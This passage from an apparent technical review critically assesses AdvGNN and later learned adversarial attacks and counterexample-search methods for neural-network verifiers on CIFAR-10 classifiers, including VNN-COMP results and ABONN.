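According to the paper's abstract, AdvGNN reduces the time required to find adversarial examples by "over 65%". Compared with MI-FGSM+, the best competitor, it does so only on the Base model, the network on which the GNN was trained. The mean time falls by 67% on that model, 23% on the Wide model and 15% on the Deep model. Compared with PGD, the reductions are 85%, 70% and 39%, respectively. The body of the paper does give the smaller gain over MI-FGSM+ on the Wide model, rounded to 20%.

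The timeout rates show a similar drop. AdvGNN solved about 114 more properties than MI-FGSM+ on the Base model, but only about 6 more out of 303 on the Wide model and 12 more out of 250 on the Deep model. The tables give averages over the three seeds but no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the two smaller differences is due to chance.

The mean times understate AdvGNN's speed on the larger models, however. Each timeout adds about 100 seconds to an attack's total, so when both attacks fail often, the failures dominate both means. On the properties that each attack solved, the average time was roughly 4.5 seconds for AdvGNN and 18 for MI-FGSM+ on the Base model, 7 and 13 on the Wide model, and 15 and 24 on the Deep model. These figures are only a rough guide, because the two attacks did not solve exactly the same properties. On the larger models, AdvGNN solved only slightly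 more properties than MI-FGSM+ but was considerably faster on the ones it solved.

The result on the Wide model is the best evidence that the GNN transfers to new networks, because the GNN was not trained on that model. The Deep result is weaker evidence, because the GNN was fine-tuned on that model for 15 minutes while the competing attacks kept the settings chosen on the Base model. The fine-tuning used a perturbation size of 0.25 for every image. Without fine-tuning, AdvGNN's 15% lead would presumably have been smaller and might have disappeared.

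### A slightly larger box

C&W and PGD failed on most of the test set, so Jaeckle and Kumar also made an easier version. They added 0.001 to every perturbation size and cut the time limit to 20 seconds. The binary search ends with a gap of less than 0.001 between $l$ and $u$, so every property in the easier set has an adversarial example, even if the original set sometimes recorded $l$.

This small change cut PGD's timeout rate on the Base model from 83% to 15%, despite the shorter limit. Jaeckle reports that AdvGNN was faster on average than MI-FGSM+ on all three models, taking 0.52 seconds compared with 1.29 on Base, 0.60 compared with 0.78 on Wide, and 1.47 compared with 1.58 on Deep. AdvGNN also timed out less often, on 0.05% of properties compared with 3.0% on Base, 0.3% compared with 1.0% on Wide, and 0.9% compared with 2.9% on Deep. C&W still timed out on at least 60% of properties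 on every model.

According to the paper, AdvGNN cut timeouts by 98% or more on Base, and by over 65% on both Wide and Deep. These percentages are correct, but on the Wide model the drop is from three properties to one. AdvGNN's lead in time on the Deep model is also small, at about 0.11 seconds. If the reported times exclude computing the GNN's features, including it could easily reverse that result.

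The increase of 0.001 that separates the easier set from the original is too small for an image stored in the usual format to represent. The sizes apply to normalised images, in which a mean is subtracted from each colour value and the result is divided by a standard deviation. For values between 0 and 1 the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the increase corresponds to at most about an eighth of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary colour value. The original, harder set is useful for measuring how well an attack searches, but an attack's large lead on it may mean little for anyone trying to fool a classifier with an actual image file.

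### Cheaper features

In his thesis, Jaeckle tested how much AdvGNN depends on the features from the convex relaxation, which take the most computation. He reran the attack on the Base model, computing these features with Wong and Kolter's faster but looser method. The mean time rose from 13.5 to 19.8 seconds and the timeout rate from 9.4% to 13.9%.

The version with the looser relaxation, which takes less compute, kept about three quarters of AdvGNN's lead over MI-FGSM+ in both time and timeouts, so most of the gain does not depend on the tighter relaxation. Jaeckle concludes that the design of the features matters, and suggests using the faster version on larger networks. The source of the remaining gain is unclear, because even the faster version has relaxation features, bounds on every neuron and messages passing through the graph. Testing a GNN without any relaxation features, or a small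 learned network that treats each pixel separately, would have helped to identify it.

### Two corrections

The 2021 paper and the thesis each give conflicting accounts of how the three target networks were trained. According to the paper's main text, they were trained with Madry and colleagues' method, which repeatedly attacks the network with PGD during training and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly. The appendix in Jaeckle and Kumar's preprint instead names Wong and Kolter's method, which trains the network against a worst-case bound from a convex relaxation. The thesis chapter on AdvGNN also names Wong and Kolter's method, but the next chapter describes the Base model as trained with Madry and colleagues' method.

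Wong and Kolter's method trains a network's weights to improve the relaxation's bounds, so the relaxation probably describes that network more accurately than it would others. AdvGNN takes several of its features from such a relaxation, so it may have an advantage on networks trained this way.

Jaeckle also tested AdvGNN on a network trained with Madry's method instead of Wong and Kolter's. He used the Wide model's architecture, fine-tuned the GNN on the new network, and ran three attacks on 101 properties with a 20-second limit. AdvGNN timed out on 13.6% of the properties, MI-FGSM+ on 22.5%, and PGD on 78.2%. AdvGNN took 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for MI-FGSM+. Its advantage is therefore not limited to networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, but the test does not show that the GNN can transfer between the two kinds of network without fine-tuning.

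The test set also needs a correction, because Jaeckle and Kumar drew each box around the normalised image without checking that every point in it corresponded to a real image. A white pixel, for instance, already has the highest possible value, but the box allows an attack to raise it further. Some of the adversarial examples counted as successes are therefore not real images. All the attacks searched the same boxes, so the comparison between them is still meaningful, but the timeout rates are a weaker guide to how these classifiers would handle real images.

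Jaeckle built corrected sets that apply the perturbation before normalisation and keep every value in the valid range. The easier and harder versions each have 250 properties per model. At about two GPU-hours per property, generating all 1,500 would take about 3,000 GPU-hours. He still used the original set for the AdvGNN experiments in the thesis because its definition of the box matches the one in Lu and Kumar's verification properties, which he hoped would make the GNN easier to use in a verifier later. The thesis reports no AdvGNN results on the corrected sets.

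### Missing competitors

Jaeckle and Kumar chose PGD, MI-FGSM+ and C&W because several surveys described these attacks as state of the art. The most important omission is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks, and its versions of PGD adjust their own step size, which would have reduced the concern that the competing attacks were badly tuned. AutoAttack became a standard way to measure robustness. In 2024, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir still treated it as the state of the art in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, and reported an attack five times faster. Jaeckle's thesis mentions AutoAttack only as something that could be combined with his later attack. Comparing it directly with AdvGNN would need some care, because AutoAttack normally accepts any wrong class, while each property here specifies a particular one.

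The experiments also don't compare AdvGNN with another attack that learns its steps. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, had already trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to replace PGD during adversarial training. Comparing AdvGNN with such a method would show whether the gain comes mostly from learning the steps or from AdvGNN's graph and verification features. The experiments leave out PGD with the Adam optimiser too, which Jaeckle used as a baseline in 2022.

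All the experiments use CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks, the largest with fewer than 7,000 hidden neurons. AdvGNN's lead over MI-FGSM+ was much smaller on the Wide and Deep models than on the Base model. Two larger networks are too few to establish a trend, particularly as the GNN was fine-tuned for one of them, but the results give little reason to expect a 67% reduction in time on a network many times their size.

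### The cost of training

PGD needs no training, whereas AdvGNN needs a GNN trained on a set of properties. The reported attack times do not include this training time. Jaeckle addresses the issue in his thesis when discussing his 2022 attack, which also uses a GNN. He argues that applications such as verification and adversarial training call an attack many times, so faster attacks make up for the time spent training once, and that a GNN that transfers to new networks rarely needs retraining.

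The figures for the Deep model allow a rough check of this argument for AdvGNN. On that model, the attack saves about 9 seconds per property compared with MI-FGSM+, which makes up for the 15 minutes of fine-tuning after about 100 properties. This does not count the original training on the Base model or the long PGD searches that produced the 2,500 training properties. The argument is reasonable for someone who attacks thousands of properties on similar networks, but less convincing for a single evaluation of a new kind of network. The experiments do not test whether the GNN would keep working during adversarial training, where the target's weights change constantly and the network differs more and more from the one the GNN learned on.

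### No independent comparison

No other research group appears to have published a comparison that includes AdvGNN, and no one outside Kumar's group appears to have used its test set. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the report on a contest between verification tools, cites the AdvGNN paper but does not replicate its results. All the results above therefore come from the developers of the attack. Jaeckle and Kumar have published their code, the test set and the three target networks, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons on the same properties.

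## 2022 to 2026: learning from failed attacks, and counterexample search inside verifiers

In 2022 Jaeckle and Kumar, with Aleksandr Agadzhanov and Jingyue Lu, published a second GNN-based attack in the workshop paper *Attention for Adversarial Attacks: Learning from your Mistakes*, which won a best paper award. Jaeckle also describes the method at length in his thesis. AdvGNN chooses the direction of every step, while the GNN in the 2022 method chooses which part of the box an ordinary attack such as PGD will search.

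The motivation for learning from failed attacks is that random restarts waste information. A PGD run that fails after 100 steps has computed 100 gradients, but the next run starts from a new random point and uses none of them.

### A smaller box after a failed attack

The method first runs PGD on the whole box. If the run fails, the GNN receives a summary of it. For each input value, the summary contains the ends of its permitted range, its value at the end of the run, the mean, median, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of its gradient over the run, and the last gradient. The GNN also receives features for each hidden neuron, including its bounds, its value at the end of the run and a measure of how ambiguous its ReLU is. AdvGNN does not use the history of a failed run.

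After two rounds of forward and backward passes, the GNN outputs two numbers for each input value $j$, a new lower limit $\hat l_j$ and a width $\delta_j$. If the old range runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the new one runs from $\bar l_j$ to $\bar u_j$:

$$\bar l_j = \max\{\min\{\hat l_j, u_j\},\, l_j\}, \qquad \bar u_j = \max\{\min\{\bar l_j + \delta_j, u_j\},\, \bar l_j\}.$$

The maxima and minima keep the new range inside the old one. PGD then searches the smaller box. If it fails again, the GNN narrows the box further, using the record of the latest run. A bad early choice can exclude every adversarial example, and further narrowing can't bring them back, so the method returns to the original box after a fixed number of rounds.

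For training, the group used 4,515 properties of the Base model. Each came with an adversarial example $x^*$, which PGD had found after enough restarts, and the record of a run that had failed. The loss has two parts, averaged over the $d$ input values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[\mathrm{dist}\big(x^*_j, [\bar l_j, \bar u_j]\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\bar u_j - \bar l_j}{u_j - l_j}\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.033.$$

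The first part is zero if the new range contains the known adversarial value, and otherwise it is the distance from the range to that value. The second part is the share of the old range that remains. Both are needed because the GNN could keep the whole box if it had only the first part, and would shrink the box to a point if it had only the second.

The value of $\lambda$ determines how far the GNN should narrow a range at the risk of excluding the adversarial value. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.13$, so that the old range is 0.26 wide. Moving one end inward by 0.01 lowers the second part of the loss by about 0.0013, but raises the first part by 0.01 if the adversarial value lies further out. Narrowing therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the chance that the value lies further out is below about 13%. With 3,072 input values, a box chosen this way will probably miss $x^*$ in some of them,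 but it can still be useful because it may contain other adversarial examples.

### The GNN and the Adam optimiser

With a limit of 100 seconds, the method timed out on 5.9% of properties on the Base model, 11.6% on Wide and 32.8% on Deep, with mean times of 9.4, 15.2 and 43.4 seconds. The competing attacks have identical scores in this chapter of the thesis and in the chapter on AdvGNN, so both chapters almost certainly use the same test set. On that set AdvGNN timed out more often, at 9.4%, 18.5% and 43.2%, even though its GNN had extra training on the Deep model and the 2022 GNN had none.

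Jaeckle compares the result on the Base model with standard PGD, which timed out on 83%. This comparison makes the GNN look more effective than it is, because the 2022 method uses PGD-Adam instead of standard PGD. PGD-Adam replaces the sign of the gradient with a step from the optimiser Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adapts the step size for each input value.

A separate experiment on the Base model roughly distinguishes the two effects. It includes I-FGSM, which is almost identical to standard PGD, and PGD-Adam, each with and without the GNN. The table gives the timeout rates.

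| Steps | Without the GNN | With the GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient (I-FGSM) | 60.8% | 10% |
| Adam (PGD-Adam) | 9% | 1% |

Adam alone helped about as much as the GNN alone, and the two together did better than either. The size of Adam's effect is uncertain, because every attack in this experiment used a step size of 0.1, and standard PGD had done better at 0.01 in earlier tuning. The experiment also seems to use easier properties than the main experiment, because plain MI-FGSM timed out on only 5.6% of them but had found no adversarial examples on the validation set for AdvGNN. The 9% for PGD-Adam is therefore not comparable with the main results for the 2022 method or AdvGNN.

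The GNN improved all seven attacks in the experiment, although it was trained only with PGD-Adam. But the weakest attacks remained weak. MI-FGM, which uses momentum but not the sign of the gradient, still timed out on 77% of properties, down from 99%.

Jaeckle also compared PGD-Adam with and without the GNN on all three models, using the corrected test set, in which every permitted input is a real image. The GNN reduced timeouts from 16.1% to 4.0% on the Base model. This gain transferred well to the Wide model, where timeouts fell from 18.8% to 5.6%, but poorly to the Deep model, where they fell only from 25.1% to 22.1%. Adam may therefore account for much of the method's lead over MI-FGSM+ and AdvGNN on the Deep model in the main results.

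A further test by Jaeckle supports learning from failed runs. A similar GNN that did not use them failed to beat all the competing attacks. Jaeckle also suggests running AdvGNN inside the smaller boxes, but the thesis does not test this.

### A learned verifier that improves the lower bounds

The smaller box resembles a subproblem in branch and bound, but the attack ignores the rest of the original box without proving it safe. The method could therefore help a verifier find counterexamples, but it could not prove a property. Jaeckle's suggestions for future work include building either of his attacks into a complete verifier.

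The group's own learned verifier improved the lower bounds instead. Jaeckle and Kumar published it in 2023 as *Neural Lower Bounds for Verification*, and the thesis also describes it. The verifier uses the same relaxed problem that supplies some of AdvGNN's features. Supergradient ascent, a standard method, improves the multipliers $\rho$ over 500 steps, while the new GNN outputs the direction of each step and takes only 100.

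Learning to choose $\rho$ carries little risk here, because a poor choice gives a loose bound but never a false proof. A poor choice can still waste time, so if the GNN's bound for a subproblem does not improve enough on its parent problem's bound, the verifier switches to supergradient ascent for that subproblem and all subproblems split from it.

On Lu and Kumar's verification properties, the GNN reduced the mean time by 21% on the Base model, 18% on Wide and 11% on Deep, compared with supergradient ascent. Adding a GNN that chooses the splits increased these reductions to 53%, 57% and 69%. The share of properties that timed out after an hour fell from 4.5% to 1.5% on Base, from 12.9% to 5.0% on Wide and from 4.0% to 0.4% on Deep.

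Almost all of these properties are true, so a better attack would have made little difference to the results. Jaeckle notes that more efficient upper bounds could improve the verifier on false properties, where AdvGNN might help.

### The attacks that verifiers run

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its reports include descriptions by each tool's developers, some of which name the attack the tool uses.

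The OVAL group's 2021 entry is the most telling case because Jaeckle and Kumar developed it with Alessandro De Palma. According to Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, the entry searched for counterexamples with a version of MI-FGSM that the team had adapted to more general properties. Their report cites the AdvGNN paper only as one of several works that had used the group's verification dataset.

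Other entries that year also relied on standard methods. In its incomplete mode, ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, ran PGD before attempting a proof. VeriNet, from Imperial College London, included a gradient-based local search. DNNF, from the University of Virginia, searched only for counterexamples, using its own version of PGD.

OVAL settled 636 instances, the competition's term for properties with a time limit. It found counterexamples for 175 of them, and no tool found more than 177. The four leading tools differed much more in their number of proofs, from 461 to 589. A stronger attack could have put OVAL well ahead on counterexamples only if every tool had missed the counterexamples to many false properties.

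The group's own benchmark that year had 30 instances on networks with the same layer sizes as the Base, Wide and Deep models, and the group had chosen the perturbation sizes to exclude easy cases. OVAL proved 12 properties, found counterexamples for 2 and left 16 unsettled. No tool found more than two counterexamples. Some of the unsettled properties may be false, and those would have been a natural test for AdvGNN.

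By 2026 the competition was much larger, with 3,373 instances in its main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe several ways of searching for counterexamples:

- SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool from RWTH Aachen, runs PGD first and then tries to prove the property with fast bounds. It never splits the problem.
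- n2v, from Vanderbilt University, also uses PGD, while the older NNV from the same group first tries a fixed number of sample inputs.
- Agate runs a simple attack in parallel with branch and bound.
- SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It spreads sample points evenly over the permitted inputs and refines the most promising ones with general-purpose optimisers.

The descriptions of the two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, do not name an attack.

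The table gives the results of the winner in both years, with OVAL and SuperSimple for comparison. The 2026 figures cover the main track.

| Year | Tool | Settled | By counterexample | By proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | 766 | 177 | 589 |
| 2021 | OVAL | 636 | 175 | 461 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| 2026 | SuperSimple | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

In 2026 SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, and it ran without a GPU. Ordinary PGD could therefore probably find most of the counterexamples that the best verifiers find. α,β-CROWN left only about 200 instances unsettled, and an unknown share of those have no counterexample. The 2026 rules also gave no bonus for speed, so a faster attack would earn a verifier points only by finding counterexamples that it would otherwise miss.

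The α,β-CROWN team deliberately included false properties in its benchmark SoundnessBench whose counterexamples are hard for PGD to find. The benchmark is meant to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof, but it could also be used to test stronger attacks.

The 2026 competition also tightened its checks on counterexamples. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of the network, and the input must lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers don't use the result to refute another tool's proof. This matters for attacks such as AdvGNN that stop as soon as the adversarial loss reaches zero, because rounding differences between computers can change the sign of a loss that close to zero.

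### Using branch and bound to look for counterexamples

In most of these tools, the attack is largely separate from the proof. Two other methods use branch and bound to guide the search for a counterexample.

The first comes from Huan Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also developed α,β-CROWN. Their 2022 paper, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, describes an attack that searches over the on and off states of the ReLUs instead of searching the space of images directly. Fixing every ReLU removes the problem of local minima, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. The attack uses a verifier's lower bounds to choose the most promising partial combinations, and fast gradient attacks to find good starting points. Because it skips the other combinations, it can't prove a property, but it found adversarial examples where attacks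 on the image itself had failed.

In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present ABONN, a verifier that keeps the ability to prove properties but changes the order in which branch and bound visits the subproblems. Their simple baseline visits them in the order they arise. The order matters mainly when the property is false, because the verifier can then avoid most of the work by reaching a subproblem that contains a counterexample early.

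ABONN gives each unsettled subproblem a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}}.$$

Here depth is the number of splits so far, $K$ is the number of ReLUs in the network, and $\hat p$ is the subproblem's lower bound, which is negative. Dividing by $\hat p_{\min}$ keeps the second term between 0 and 1. A bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real counterexample than a loose relaxation. A strongly negative bound also suggests a counterexample, but less reliably.

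Fukuda and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which worked best in their tests. At that value, ten more splits add only about 0.001 to the score in a network with 4,852 ReLUs, so the ranking must depend mostly on the bounds.

Always following the highest score could trap the search in an unpromising branch. ABONN therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives some priority to branches it has explored less. In a small example from the paper, the original problem has a bound of $-2.7$ and its two halves have bounds of $-2.52$ and $-2.65$. ABONN explores the second half first and finds a counterexample there, using two fewer subproblems than the baseline.

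The evaluation covers 552 problems on five networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The table shows how many each verifier solved.

| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

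ABONN solved far more problems than the others on CIFAR-10, but slightly fewer than the baseline on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The abstract gives maximum speed-ups over the baseline of 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, but the paper's discussion gives a range of about 20 to 80 times for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ABONN's average time was no better than the baseline's.

On the Deep network, ABONN was faster on true properties as well as false ones. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that visiting the subproblems in a different order also led to better choices of which ReLU to split.

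The CIFAR-10 results are hard to apply to the best current tools for two reasons. The machine Fukuda and colleagues describe has an eight-core processor and no GPU, while α,β-CROWN is designed to run on GPUs. The baseline also has no separate gradient attack. A few seconds of PGD might have found counterexamples to many of the false properties before branch and bound began, leaving ABONN less to gain.

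ABONN has had some influence on later tools. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, came tenth in the 2026 competition. Its developers, two of whom also worked on ABONN, cite ABONN as one of several sources for their search. ACT found 759 counterexamples, fewer than SuperSimple, but it also entered fewer benchmarks. It combines so many techniques that we can infer little about ABONN from its score.

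### AdvGNN in verifiers

No verifier appears to have adopted AdvGNN. It is not mentioned in any of the tool descriptions in the 2021 and 2026 competition reports, and the group that developed it used MI-FGSM in its own entry.

Practical difficulties probably explain part of this. The 2026 benchmarks include transformers, networks with residual connections, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. PGD needs only a gradient, so it runs on almost all of them unchanged. AdvGNN needs a graph that matches each network, bounds on every neuron, and a trained GNN. Jaeckle lists larger networks and residual connections as future work for both of his attacks.

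AdvGNN would also benefit from running inside a verifier rather than as a stand-alone attack, because a verifier of the kind the group built already computes much of what AdvGNN's features require for every subproblem. After each split, the GNN could use the tighter bounds with little extra computation. Nobody appears to have tried this, so it is unclear whether it would find counterexamples sooner than restarting PGD.
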